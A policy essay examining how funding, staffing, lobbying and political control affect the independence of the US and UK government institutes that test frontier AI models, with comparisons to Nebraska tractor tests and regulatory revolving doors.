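Suppose a center has $3 million a year left after paying its staff, and a thorough test uses $500,000 worth of computing. The center can afford six tests a year. If the labs waive the charge, it can run as many as its staff can handle, say 20. Fourteen of those tests then depend on the waiver, and a director who reports the number of tests to Congress each year will be reluctant to lose them. The waiver costs a lab less than the list price, since the lab pays only for running the model.

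A bigger public budget would reduce this dependence. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the center could benefit from more resources. The administration then asked Congress to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut NIST's overall budget from $1.18 billion (excluding projects requested by individual members of Congress) to $854 million.

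The request ties the extra money to commercial goals. It lists faster innovation, global adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" before it mentions testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. With the money, the center would need fewer favors from the labs, but its budget would depend partly on helping them sell their products. Britain has a milder version of this problem. DSIT, the department that funds UK AISI, also set up a Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025 with up to £500 million to build up the country's AI industry.

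### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The clearest case of company money in an institute's work is UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems act as people intend. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities, investors and companies, and the total had reached £27 million by February 2026. Four of the backers build frontier models or sell access to them.

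| Company | Joined | Disclosed contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | None disclosed |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | None disclosed |

The Amazon figure comes from the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* and the OpenAI figure from its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the fund. Outsiders can't calculate the four companies' combined share, because two of the amounts are undisclosed and the announcements don't make clear whether the total includes Amazon's credits. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so the companies' interests overlap.

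UK AISI runs the selection. For the first round it received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its researchers reviewed the initial ideas and helped the shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A separate panel then assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the researchers who had helped applicants stayed off the panel so that they could not argue for those applicants. Officials also considered conflicts of interest from the first stage.

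But *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* from the AI Security Institute also lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria", and the final decisions draw on those reviews. The guidance does not limit this right to governments and charities, or require funders to publish their criteria.

OpenAI denies having used its money this way. It said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects that the round could fund. The timing supports this, since the government announced OpenAI's pledge and the first grants together, when the experts had presumably finished scoring. In any later round, however, applicants would know from the start that OpenAI was a funder, and some might avoid proposals that could embarrass it. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment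 Project*, the institute had planned a second round for summer 2026 but later called a similar program that year unlikely.

Some conflicts of interest also have little to do with corporate money. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, is one of the project's seven expert advisers, and one of the first grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. Another adviser works at Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing who receives grants. The field is so small that a board without such ties would probably lack much of the relevant knowledge.

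So far the companies' money seems to have done little harm. It goes to outside researchers, and two months after OpenAI's pledge, UK AISI reported that its testers had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards. Grantees keep the rights to their inventions and the project gets only a non-exclusive license, so no company can get exclusive rights to the results the way Eli Lilly did with Iowa State's cattle hormone. Private money in agriculture mostly drew scientists toward applied questions, but the project's early grants include a lot of basic research with no obvious buyer, such as work by economists at Yale and MIT on rules and incentives for AI systems.

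A more realistic worry is that company money could affect which topics are studied. Under one criterion, reviewers consider how a proposal meets "industry or regulatory needs", and those needs can conflict. Companies have good reasons to fund research that makes their models more reliable, but much less reason to fund a study of how to catch a lab that overstates the safety of its model. If UK AISI came to rely on company money for most of its outside research, studies like that could go unfunded without anybody rejecting them.

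### Why OpenAI wants a stronger US center

Labs can also influence an institute's public budget by lobbying for it. In June 2026 Sam Altman spent a week in Washington asking lawmakers for more money for testing at the Commerce Department and for more specialists in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also urged them to reject any requirement that labs get government approval before releasing a model, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. That week OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which called for the center to become the federal government's primary institution for frontier AI safety.

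On a generous reading, OpenAI wants what the public should want. The company argued in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that testing frontier models requires expertise, resources and access that no state can fully replicate. Labs also gain from a competent tester. Reich (2025), a political philosopher who worked at the US center, said in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that voluntary testing had not been hard to negotiate because it served the companies' interests. It gave them credibility and some protection against liability if something went badly wrong. A tester with a dozen staff and no computing budget gives them much less of either.

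Some people also see the lack of blocking power as an advantage. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who thought the plan seemed reasonable. Ball argued that having a civilian agency test models in mostly unclassified ways would keep the process from becoming a licensing regime.

Skeptics think OpenAI is offering money for testing to avoid stronger government powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* pointed out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release. OpenAI also asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks, so it would face fewer binding state rules and a federal tester that could only report. The plan would also let OpenAI, a company under test, shape the center's agenda. In it, OpenAI asks the center to treat AI systems that improve themselves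 as an urgent priority, which may be the right choice.

OpenAI later shifted its position, writing that AI systems speeding up AI development demanded more than voluntary commitments and calling for mandatory national regulation with common testing requirements. This makes it harder to argue that the company only ever wanted a weak tester. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* criticized the proposal, noting that a large lab already does everything it lists, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply.

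Both readings of OpenAI's motive fit what it did in June. Its position on a bill that gave the center both $28 million and the power to stop a release would distinguish them, and in June Altman was lobbying against a power of that kind. The center could use the money whatever the motive. But if its budget grew mainly because a lab lobbied for it, officials would have a reason to stay on good terms with that lab, because they would know it could stop lobbying.

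### The Nebraska tractor tests

Companies can pay for tests without controlling the results. The University of Nebraska has tested tractors since 1920, and the manufacturers pay the fees. The tests began because Wilmot Crozier, a Nebraska farmer, tried two brands of tractor that performed terribly. Crozier was later elected to the state legislature and, with state senator Charles Warner, sponsored the Nebraska Tractor Test Law of 1919.

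Under that law, a company needed a permit for every tractor model it sold in Nebraska. To get one, it had to submit an ordinary production tractor to the university, where a board of three engineers supervised the test and compared the results with the company's claims. The company also had to keep a service station with spare parts within reasonable shipping distance of its customers.

The engineers connect the tractor to a dynamometer, which measures power, and then have it pull a measured load around a track. They record power, pull, speed and fuel use. Each model gets a numbered public report, signed by the engineers, that lists any repairs the tractor needed during testing. The law now exempts smaller tractors and accepts tests that follow an international code of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

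A fee normally gives the payer influence, because a dissatisfied client can take its business elsewhere. In 1920, however, a tractor company had no other laboratory to go to, and if it refused the test, or withdrew a model that was doing badly, it could not sell that model in Nebraska. In the bargaining model's terms, refusal was expensive, so the university could publish a bad result without fear of losing its next test. Two proposals for AI, pooled fees and assigned auditors, would similarly limit a company's choice of tester.

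The fixed procedure protected the engineers from subtler pressure, because they could not give a friendly company an easier test without departing from the standard steps. It also let farmers compare one report with another. Farmers who bought a tractor because of a good report would also know within a season whether it could pull a plow, so a lenient laboratory would soon have lost its reputation.

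The tests could hardly have lasted a century without earning the trust of manufacturers and buyers. It is less clear how much they improved the tractors. Many poor brands disappeared in the early 1920s, but farm prices collapsed in the same years and would have ruined weak companies anyway.

| Protection | Nebraska tractor tests | Frontier model tests by the US center and UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | No permit to sell a covered model without a test | None; labs take part voluntarily |
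| Fixed procedure | Same published steps for each model | Institutes choose the tests and keep some of them secret |
| Publication | Numbered report on each tested model | No general duty to publish |
| Sample | Ordinary production machine | Often an early version or one with weakened safeguards |

A legal mandate is the most important of the missing protections, because the others mean little if a company can withdraw from testing. A fixed procedure is probably the hardest to copy, because a hacking test that was difficult last year may be trivial for this year's models, whereas a horsepower hasn't changed since 1920. The test questions also have to stay secret. But an institute could fix some things in advance, such as the minimum number of attempts and the date by which it will publish. It would then have to explain any exception it made for a particular lab.

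Lenient reports are also harder to catch in AI testing than in tractor testing, where farmers could see how a tractor performed in their own fields. If an institute wrongly reports that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon, nobody may discover the mistake for years, and by then the harm could be enormous. An institute therefore needs stronger rules than the tractor laboratory did.

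### Where the testers come from

People mostly learn how frontier models work by helping to build them, so the institutes hire people who have done that. UK AISI's technical staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at both. Paul Christiano, who was responsible for developing the US center's tests in its first year, had earlier led a research team at OpenAI.

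Experience at an AI lab improves the testing. Someone who has trained a large model knows which settings bring out its abilities and can tell when a developer's explanation doesn't make sense. A tester without that background might accept a weak excuse or miss a dangerous ability because of poor prompts. Keeping former lab employees out of an institute would make it more independent on paper, but developers could mislead it more easily.

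Former employees can also bring a lab's assumptions with them. Someone who spent five years at a company that treats a certain risk as manageable may never think to test for it, even after selling every share and losing touch with old colleagues. A shared outlook also seems to have mattered more than grants in land-grant research. Hiring from several labs, and from fields such as public health, would help because people with different assumptions are more likely to question each other's.

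Pay is the main obstacle to recruitment. The Federation of American Scientists reported that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the maximum salary for most federal employees, and that senior researchers earn at least five times that maximum. The maximum was about $195,000 in 2025. A new PhD who joined the government at that salary would give up about half of a $390,000 package, and a senior researcher at least $780,000 a year. Some would also have to deal with shares in their old company.

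But the federation also noted that many leading researchers have looked for university jobs at drastically lower pay because they want the freedom to choose their problems and publish. An institute can offer some of that freedom, but only if it publishes. In November 2026 ABC News reported that the US center had stopped publishing its research, which removes one of its few advantages over labs in recruiting.

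The federation's solution is a new national AI laboratory that the government would fund but an outside organization would run. It would be free of civil service pay limits, which would make hiring easier without company money. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation also described a separate proposal for a foundation that would raise philanthropic and private money to support NIST, giving companies another way to contribute.

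People also move from the institutes to the labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the US center's first director, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic, which had signed an access agreement with the center while Kelly was there. Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 and promised to give the money to charity. Neither move is evidence that Kelly or Sunak favored a company while in office, but their former colleagues can see that such jobs are available.

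### Staff on loan

Governments can also borrow staff whose salaries someone else pays. Stanford lent Reich, a professor on sabbatical, to the US center at no charge. Reich joined in April 2024 as roughly the fifth member of staff and left in January 2025. Congress had given the center no budget of its own, so the Commerce Department paid for it with what Reich called "couch change".

Under American law, outside bodies, often universities or foundations, can pay for people who then work as full-time government employees. Reich found this arrangement strange. Its usual basis is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which covers universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits. It doesn't cover ordinary companies, so an AI company can't use it to place its own staff inside the center.

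A professor on loan may be more independent than a permanent employee who hopes to join a lab. Reich had a secure post at Stanford to return to and did not need to impress OpenAI. The independence of staff on loan from a foundation is harder to assess, since the foundation chooses whom to pay for and may have strong views about AI policy. If a lab or its investors fund the foundation, company money could reach the center's staff indirectly.

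Staff loans are also temporary. Reich seriously considered staying but left, partly to spend the rest of the sabbatical on other projects and partly because the center's future looked uncertain. A center that depends on borrowed staff keeps losing people who know how a particular lab behaved the last time it supplied a model, while the lab's own negotiators may have been there throughout.

### The removal of Collin Burns

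In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the US center. Within days it replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job and why the department replaced Burns.

The department said it selected Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had "decided to move in a different direction". The story originally said that Burns would leave the center, but the outlet later changed that wording.

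Other reports describe a dismissal. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized Burns had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributed the dismissal to ties with Anthropic, and said the administration pushed Burns out after four days. ABC News reported that the director was hired and fired within days.

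Anthropic was in open conflict with the Trump administration at the time and had refused to allow the military unrestricted use of its AI. PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that in February the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defense secretary announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. This conflict makes the Post's explanation more plausible than an unexplained change of direction, though the department did not confirm it.

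Burns had just left Anthropic and, as director, would have overseen tests of its models and its rivals' models, which raised a legitimate question about independence. Usually, a new director is barred from decisions about a former employer for a time, and a deputy makes them instead. That would have been awkward at a center that tests only a handful of labs, but none of the published accounts suggests that officials considered it or objected to Burns's time at OpenAI.

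If the Post was right, the government rejected an expert because of its quarrel with one lab, which protects the center from industry influence only by accident. It also discourages recruits, because a researcher at any lab now has to consider whether the government will still favor their employer when the job starts. Fall led the center for about three months, so rejecting the expert did not bring it stable leadership.

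### Future jobs and present judgments

A tester who might want a job at a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Even without a job offer, a tester who suspects that labs don't interview people who write harsh reports may describe a serious flaw as a limitation or accept a doubtful fix. But the prospect of a job can also make testers tougher. A lab that wants people who can find weaknesses will look for those who have already found some, so breaking a famous model's safeguards can greatly improve a red-team specialist's chances of being hired.

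Research on other public bodies supports both mechanisms. Moves into industry are common. *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers* (Bien and Prasad, 2016) followed 55 people who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood disorders at the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked for or advised drug companies. These numbers do not show whether the reviewers had been lenient.

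The best evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners who later moved to a private firm had granted over 10 percent more patents to that firm than they had granted to others. They were also lenient toward other firms that could plausibly have hired them, and the effect was strongest when firms were actively hiring. The patents they granted under these conditions were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

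Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, mostly behaved differently. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Those who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally obtained tougher outcomes than their colleagues, for instance by recovering more of investors' losses. But the study found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

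The difference probably depends on what future employers can see. Lawyers can show their skill in court, but a patent examiner who rejects a weak application mainly annoys the applicant. Testing AI involves both kinds of work. Employers can see that a red team has found a universal jailbreak, so career incentives probably encourage red teams to find more of them. Deciding whether a lab's safeguards are good enough is more like examining a patent, since it depends on judgment and outsiders rarely learn how close the decision was. An institute should therefore worry more about how career incentives affect the people who write its overall conclusions than about how they affect its red teams. This is an inference from other professions, because nobody has yet compared institute staff who joined labs with those who stayed.

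### What the conflict rules cover

American rules treat a tester's old job, investments and next job differently. For one year after leaving a company, a federal employee should generally stay out of specific matters that involve it if a reasonable person would question the employee's impartiality. The agency can allow an exception. The period becomes two years if the company made a special payment of more than $10,000 to the employee, knowing that the employee was leaving for government.

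Criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that would affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child, unless an exemption or waiver applies. A tester with a large stake in a lab normally has to sell it or stay away from that lab's models. Testing a rival's models can raise the same problem, because a bad finding about one lab may help another. Selling can be difficult if the company restricts who may buy its shares.

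The same law applies once an employee starts negotiating for a job with a company. The employee must stop working on matters that affect that company, and senior officials must also notify an ethics office within three business days. But a tester who only hopes for an offer can keep working on those matters. The patent examiners were also lenient toward firms that never hired them, so a rule that starts with negotiations would miss part of the problem.

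A former official may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a particular test, that the official worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials face further limits. These rules generally don't prevent testers from joining a lab they tested the month after they leave and helping it prepare for the institute's next evaluation, as long as someone else represents the lab before the government. Most of the rules also apply to people on loan from universities.

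British civil servants must declare any shareholdings they could use their official position to benefit. The Business Appointment Rules can require them to get permission for an outside job for up to two years after they leave, and the government can delay the move or forbid them to lobby. Since October 2025 the Civil Service Commission has advised on applications from the most senior officials. For most technical staff at UK AISI, their own department decides, and it also wants the labs' help with economic growth.

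Neither country has a general rule requiring an institute to publish how many of its staff came from labs or left for them. The SEC has somewhat better information, because for two years after leaving, its former employees must notify it before they represent anyone before the agency. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, used those notices to count more than 400 former employees who planned to represent someone before the SEC between 2001 and 2010.

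## Who sets the institute's mandate

Neither the US center nor UK AISI has a statute that lists its duties, so a minister or cabinet secretary can change its remit, including what it tests for, in a press release. Each government has done so once, and the American president has also given part of the work to security agencies. Politicians made all of these decisions, though companies influenced some of them. The American politicians were in a dispute with one of the leading labs at the time.

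### From studying risks to helping industry

The US center started under President Biden as an office for understanding the risks of AI systems and advising on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It also worked on national security from early on. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* reports that the center set up the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024, with experts from several departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce outlasted the Biden administration and had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026.

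The Trump administration considered keeping "safety" in the name when it renamed the AI Safety Institute. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the press release left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation. No public account explains who removed "safety" or why.

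Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The criticism was odd because the institute could not censor or regulate anyone. Lutnick may have meant that voluntary standards tend to become mandatory, a fear that nearly stopped an executive order a year later.

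The center became "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also compares American and foreign systems and checks the foreign ones for backdoors. It represents the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

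That last duty conflicts with testing. Suppose the center finds that an American model can plan a serious cyberattack. The EU AI Office could cite the finding as a reason for stricter rules on the model's developer, so officials whose job includes opposing such rules would have a motive to word the finding blandly or share it only in private. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Still, the task does not help the center test models, and trade officials could argue with foreign regulators just as well.

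According to the public record, politicians set the new remit. NIST (2025) told its advisers that Lutnick had acted under the president's direction. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that industry groups wanted the center to survive, and argued that its core mission continued under the new name because lawmakers of both parties, companies and the public supported it. The duty to resist foreign regulation suits companies that sell in Europe, but nobody has shown that they asked for it. The change was also not mission drift in the strict sense, because Lutnick announced it openly and Congress could question him about it.

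The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center more tasks. NIST summarizes the main one as collaborating with leading American developers. The plan also requires the center to study whether Chinese models censor their answers or repeat Communist Party talking points. This added political speech to the center's work, but only in tests of foreign competitors. American labs benefit when a government report criticizes their Chinese rivals, although the rivalry between the two governments is enough to explain why the center was asked to study Chinese models.

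The center's work has since gained at least one user that is not a lab. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, the center supports evaluations of AI systems before the government buys them. A buyer wants to know about a product's faults, so this work could balance the center's role as industry's point of contact.

### The order that a phone call delayed

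Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 made officials much more interested in testing. In May, the center signed agreements with three more labs, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. The White House also drafted an executive order that would let developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its release.

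*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how that draft failed. President Trump planned to sign it on May 21 in front of the heads of the leading companies, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it began, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly told Trump that some in the industry were concerned that voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead. According to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk had also spoken with Trump in the hours before the cancellation.

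Other people in the president's coalition wanted more testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a group that took the risks seriously and wanted the order signed. Days before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

On June 2, Trump signed a previously shelved executive order on AI. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) described the shelved and signed versions as nearly identical, but the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. The law firm Jones Walker read the cut as a sign that the administration saw the review as a burden on competitiveness rather than a safeguard. There is also a practical argument for the shorter period. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed out that labs once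 released six models within three months. At that rate, a center would have about six models under review at any time with a 90-day period, but only two with a 30-day period. A center with so few staff might not be able to review more than two properly.

The signed order, White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the order does not name the US center. It works in three steps:

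1. The agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

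The order explicitly rules out any mandatory license or approval before release. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as giving the government an "early look". But the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which could be long before the public does. Just Security warned that the government and a developer might agree to restrict a powerful model to those partners indefinitely.

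The order mattered more to the US center than its 2025 name change. The center could still test models under its own agreements, but the NSA now decided which ones the government's main review process covered, based on hacking ability alone. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen would fall outside the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized the NSA's double role, since the agency helps set the standard and then judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes.

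Security agencies gained the most from the order, but none of the published accounts describes them as lobbying for it. The only explanation Frazier and Rozenshtein could find for having the Treasury run a clearinghouse for software flaws was Bessent's large role in AI policy after Mythos. The industry's influence is easier to see. After people close to the industry objected to the review, Trump delayed the order, and the version he signed gave the government a third as much time for the review as the earlier version.

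### A framework that only participants can read

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers, and the White House announced on August 3 that they had met the deadline. It did not publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

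There are good reasons to keep some of the content secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a description of the hacking tests could help hackers. But the framework was also expected to cover subjects such as confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, and publishing those parts would not help attackers. The Next Web reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not, so officials had chosen to withhold it.

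Reports differ on how much the labs saw in advance. According to The Next Web, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a meeting at the White House on August 4. They may have read an early version but not the final one. Consulting them was acceptable, since the order required it and they know what a tester would need, but it is a problem that outsiders cannot tell which of their suggestions the government accepted. Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the labs, also sent staff to the meetings. Its chief executive, an advocate of open models, had met Lutnick and Trump the week before.

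Companies without an invitation had to decide whether to join a scheme whose rules they could not read. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were discontented. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, had already warned that choosing trusted partners by a secret test would let officials favor some companies over others. The Cato Institute (2026), which supports free markets and usually opposes regulation, complained that the public would not learn the criteria, the partners or which companies the government had invited.

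In early September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, had asked for the records and then sued several agencies. The government soon handed over 132 pages. The AI critic Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

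This kind of secrecy would hide a favor to a lab as easily as a penalty against one. If officials had promised one company ten-day reviews and made a rival wait thirty days, neither Congress nor the rival could easily find out.

### Who runs the center

Chris Fall, appointed director of the center after the brief selection of Collin Burns, resigned that summer after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department made NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, acting head of the center and expected to name a permanent one within weeks. According to ABC News, it had not done so by November 8. In the meantime, administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, linked the pause to a fight inside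 the White House over who should review the most powerful models.

An executive order of September 2026 told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which led to the center's second change of name. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump considers the new word "a much more accurate term", though some agencies still use the old one. The center's list of duties is nearly identical to the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". SSTI, a nonprofit that follows research policy, reproduced the older wording, and the first duty otherwise differs from it only in omitting a reference to a particular NIST laboratory. The new name reflects the president's preference in terminology and isn't evidence about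 whom the center serves.

Reuters, relaying The Information, reported in October that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to the report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. The Associated Press reported in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That arrangement may therefore have begun in April, at the invitation of the Commerce Department, which was losing control of the center.

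Coordination was plausibly needed, because the June order had divided the work among the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and NIST, and somebody has to decide which of them tests a model when a lab offers it for only 30 days. But the request was informal, so it left no record of who approves a report and who can change it, as a formal transfer would have. Of all the changes at the US center, this one comes closest to mission drift, because nobody openly decided that the center should answer to the White House. Both accounts rely on anonymous officials, and neither describes a company asking for the move.

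### Britain's narrower remit

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed UK AISI at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The institute's 2023 founding paper had listed a wide range of topics for evaluation. Kyle's letter to Parliament and the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out the new priorities.

| Topic | Founding paper, 2023 | From February 2025 |
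|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Included | Kept as a main focus |
| Loss of human control over AI | Included | Kept |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No dedicated team | New criminal misuse team with the Home Office |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Not a focus; left to other programs |
| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Not a focus |
| Privacy and psychological harm | Included | Not mentioned |

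Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". Both could be right if the institute had never done much on bias, in which case Kyle dropped a written commitment but ended hardly any research. The last row of the table deserves more attention than it got. Kyle gave a reason for leaving out bias, but the announcement didn't mention privacy or psychological harm, so nobody had to defend leaving them out.

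The institute continued some work on social questions. In December 2025, its researchers helped publish a large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions. When a remit is written for a press release, an institute can still do work that the minister didn't mention, as long as the director wants to continue it and has the staff.

Kyle, an elected politician, made this change and publicly defended it. The timing suggests some influence from Washington. Days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance criticized excessive caution about AI. Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle "struck a very similar note" when he spoke of helping to "unleash AI and grow the economy". Kyle told Parliament that the new remit matched what the public expected of the institute, but he cited no survey or consultation.

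The same press release announced the technology department's partnership with Anthropic, with a statement from Dario Amodei. No published evidence supports the idea that the new remit was part of a deal, but announcing the two together was unfortunate because it encouraged that reading. The remit kept the tests most likely to embarrass Anthropic, whose models were getting better at the tasks UK AISI would examine. Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which exempted no lab.

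Security agencies gained influence in Britain too. The institute would work more closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the defense ministry, and with the National Cyber Security Centre. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticized this change because labs were also supplying AI for military and intelligence use, which carries its own security risks. Security agencies may one day depend on the models the institute tests, so they are not neutral advisers on whether those models are safe enough.

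UK AISI still has the name and broad remit that Kyle gave it. Its recent work suggests that British officials interpret "security" broadly. It investigated Mythos 5 and sent the prime minister a warning about safety methods, which an institute confined to terrorists and criminals would have had no reason to do. In 2026 it carried out a joint project with the US center. UK AISI is still part of the technology department, but the US center's place in government has become unclear.

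### Did industry capture the US center?

Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires a harmful outcome and an identifiable channel of influence. The shortened review period is the best candidate. The channel is unusually well documented, down to the morning of the call, and the texts before and after can be compared. Whether the public was harmed depends on how long a good test takes. The cut did little harm if the NSA can measure a model's hacking ability in three weeks, but if it needs two months, people close to the industry obtained a weaker safeguard for everyone. By contrast, several duties in the June 2025 remit clearly favor industry, but no channel of influence is known.

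Anyone who argues that the institute has been captured also has to explain the administration's treatment of Anthropic. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Jones Walker. The administration later told federal agencies to drop the company's products, and on April 30, 2026 it blocked wider access to Mythos. The Burns episode did not help Anthropic either, whichever account of it is right.

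Critics of the institutes usually worry that labs will capture them to get lenient tests. Sacks accused Anthropic of a different kind of capture, in which a lab gets strict rules that hurt its rivals more. As the bargaining model showed, mandatory testing can favor a lab that already volunteers. But a rule that benefits a lab can also protect the public, so the benefit proves little about the lab's motives or the rule's merits.

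The record fits badly with a center that the leading labs control. OpenAI lobbied in June 2026 for a stronger, better-funded center. In the following months the center lost its director, stopped publishing and came under informal White House supervision. The administration shared only one of OpenAI's goals, more money for the center. Hostility to Anthropic does not prove that the other labs had no influence, and some of them may have welcomed its troubles.

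Political control explains more of these events. The president and a few advisers decided who ran the center, which agencies took over parts of its work and how much the public heard about it. Companies had influence when they could reach those people. Zuckerberg and Musk could speak to the president, while a small lab could not get invited to a staff meeting. Access also mattered in land-grant research, where large growers got their way mainly because scientists consulted nobody else. But scientists throughout the country took part in those decisions, whereas a single conversation in Washington could change national policy overnight.

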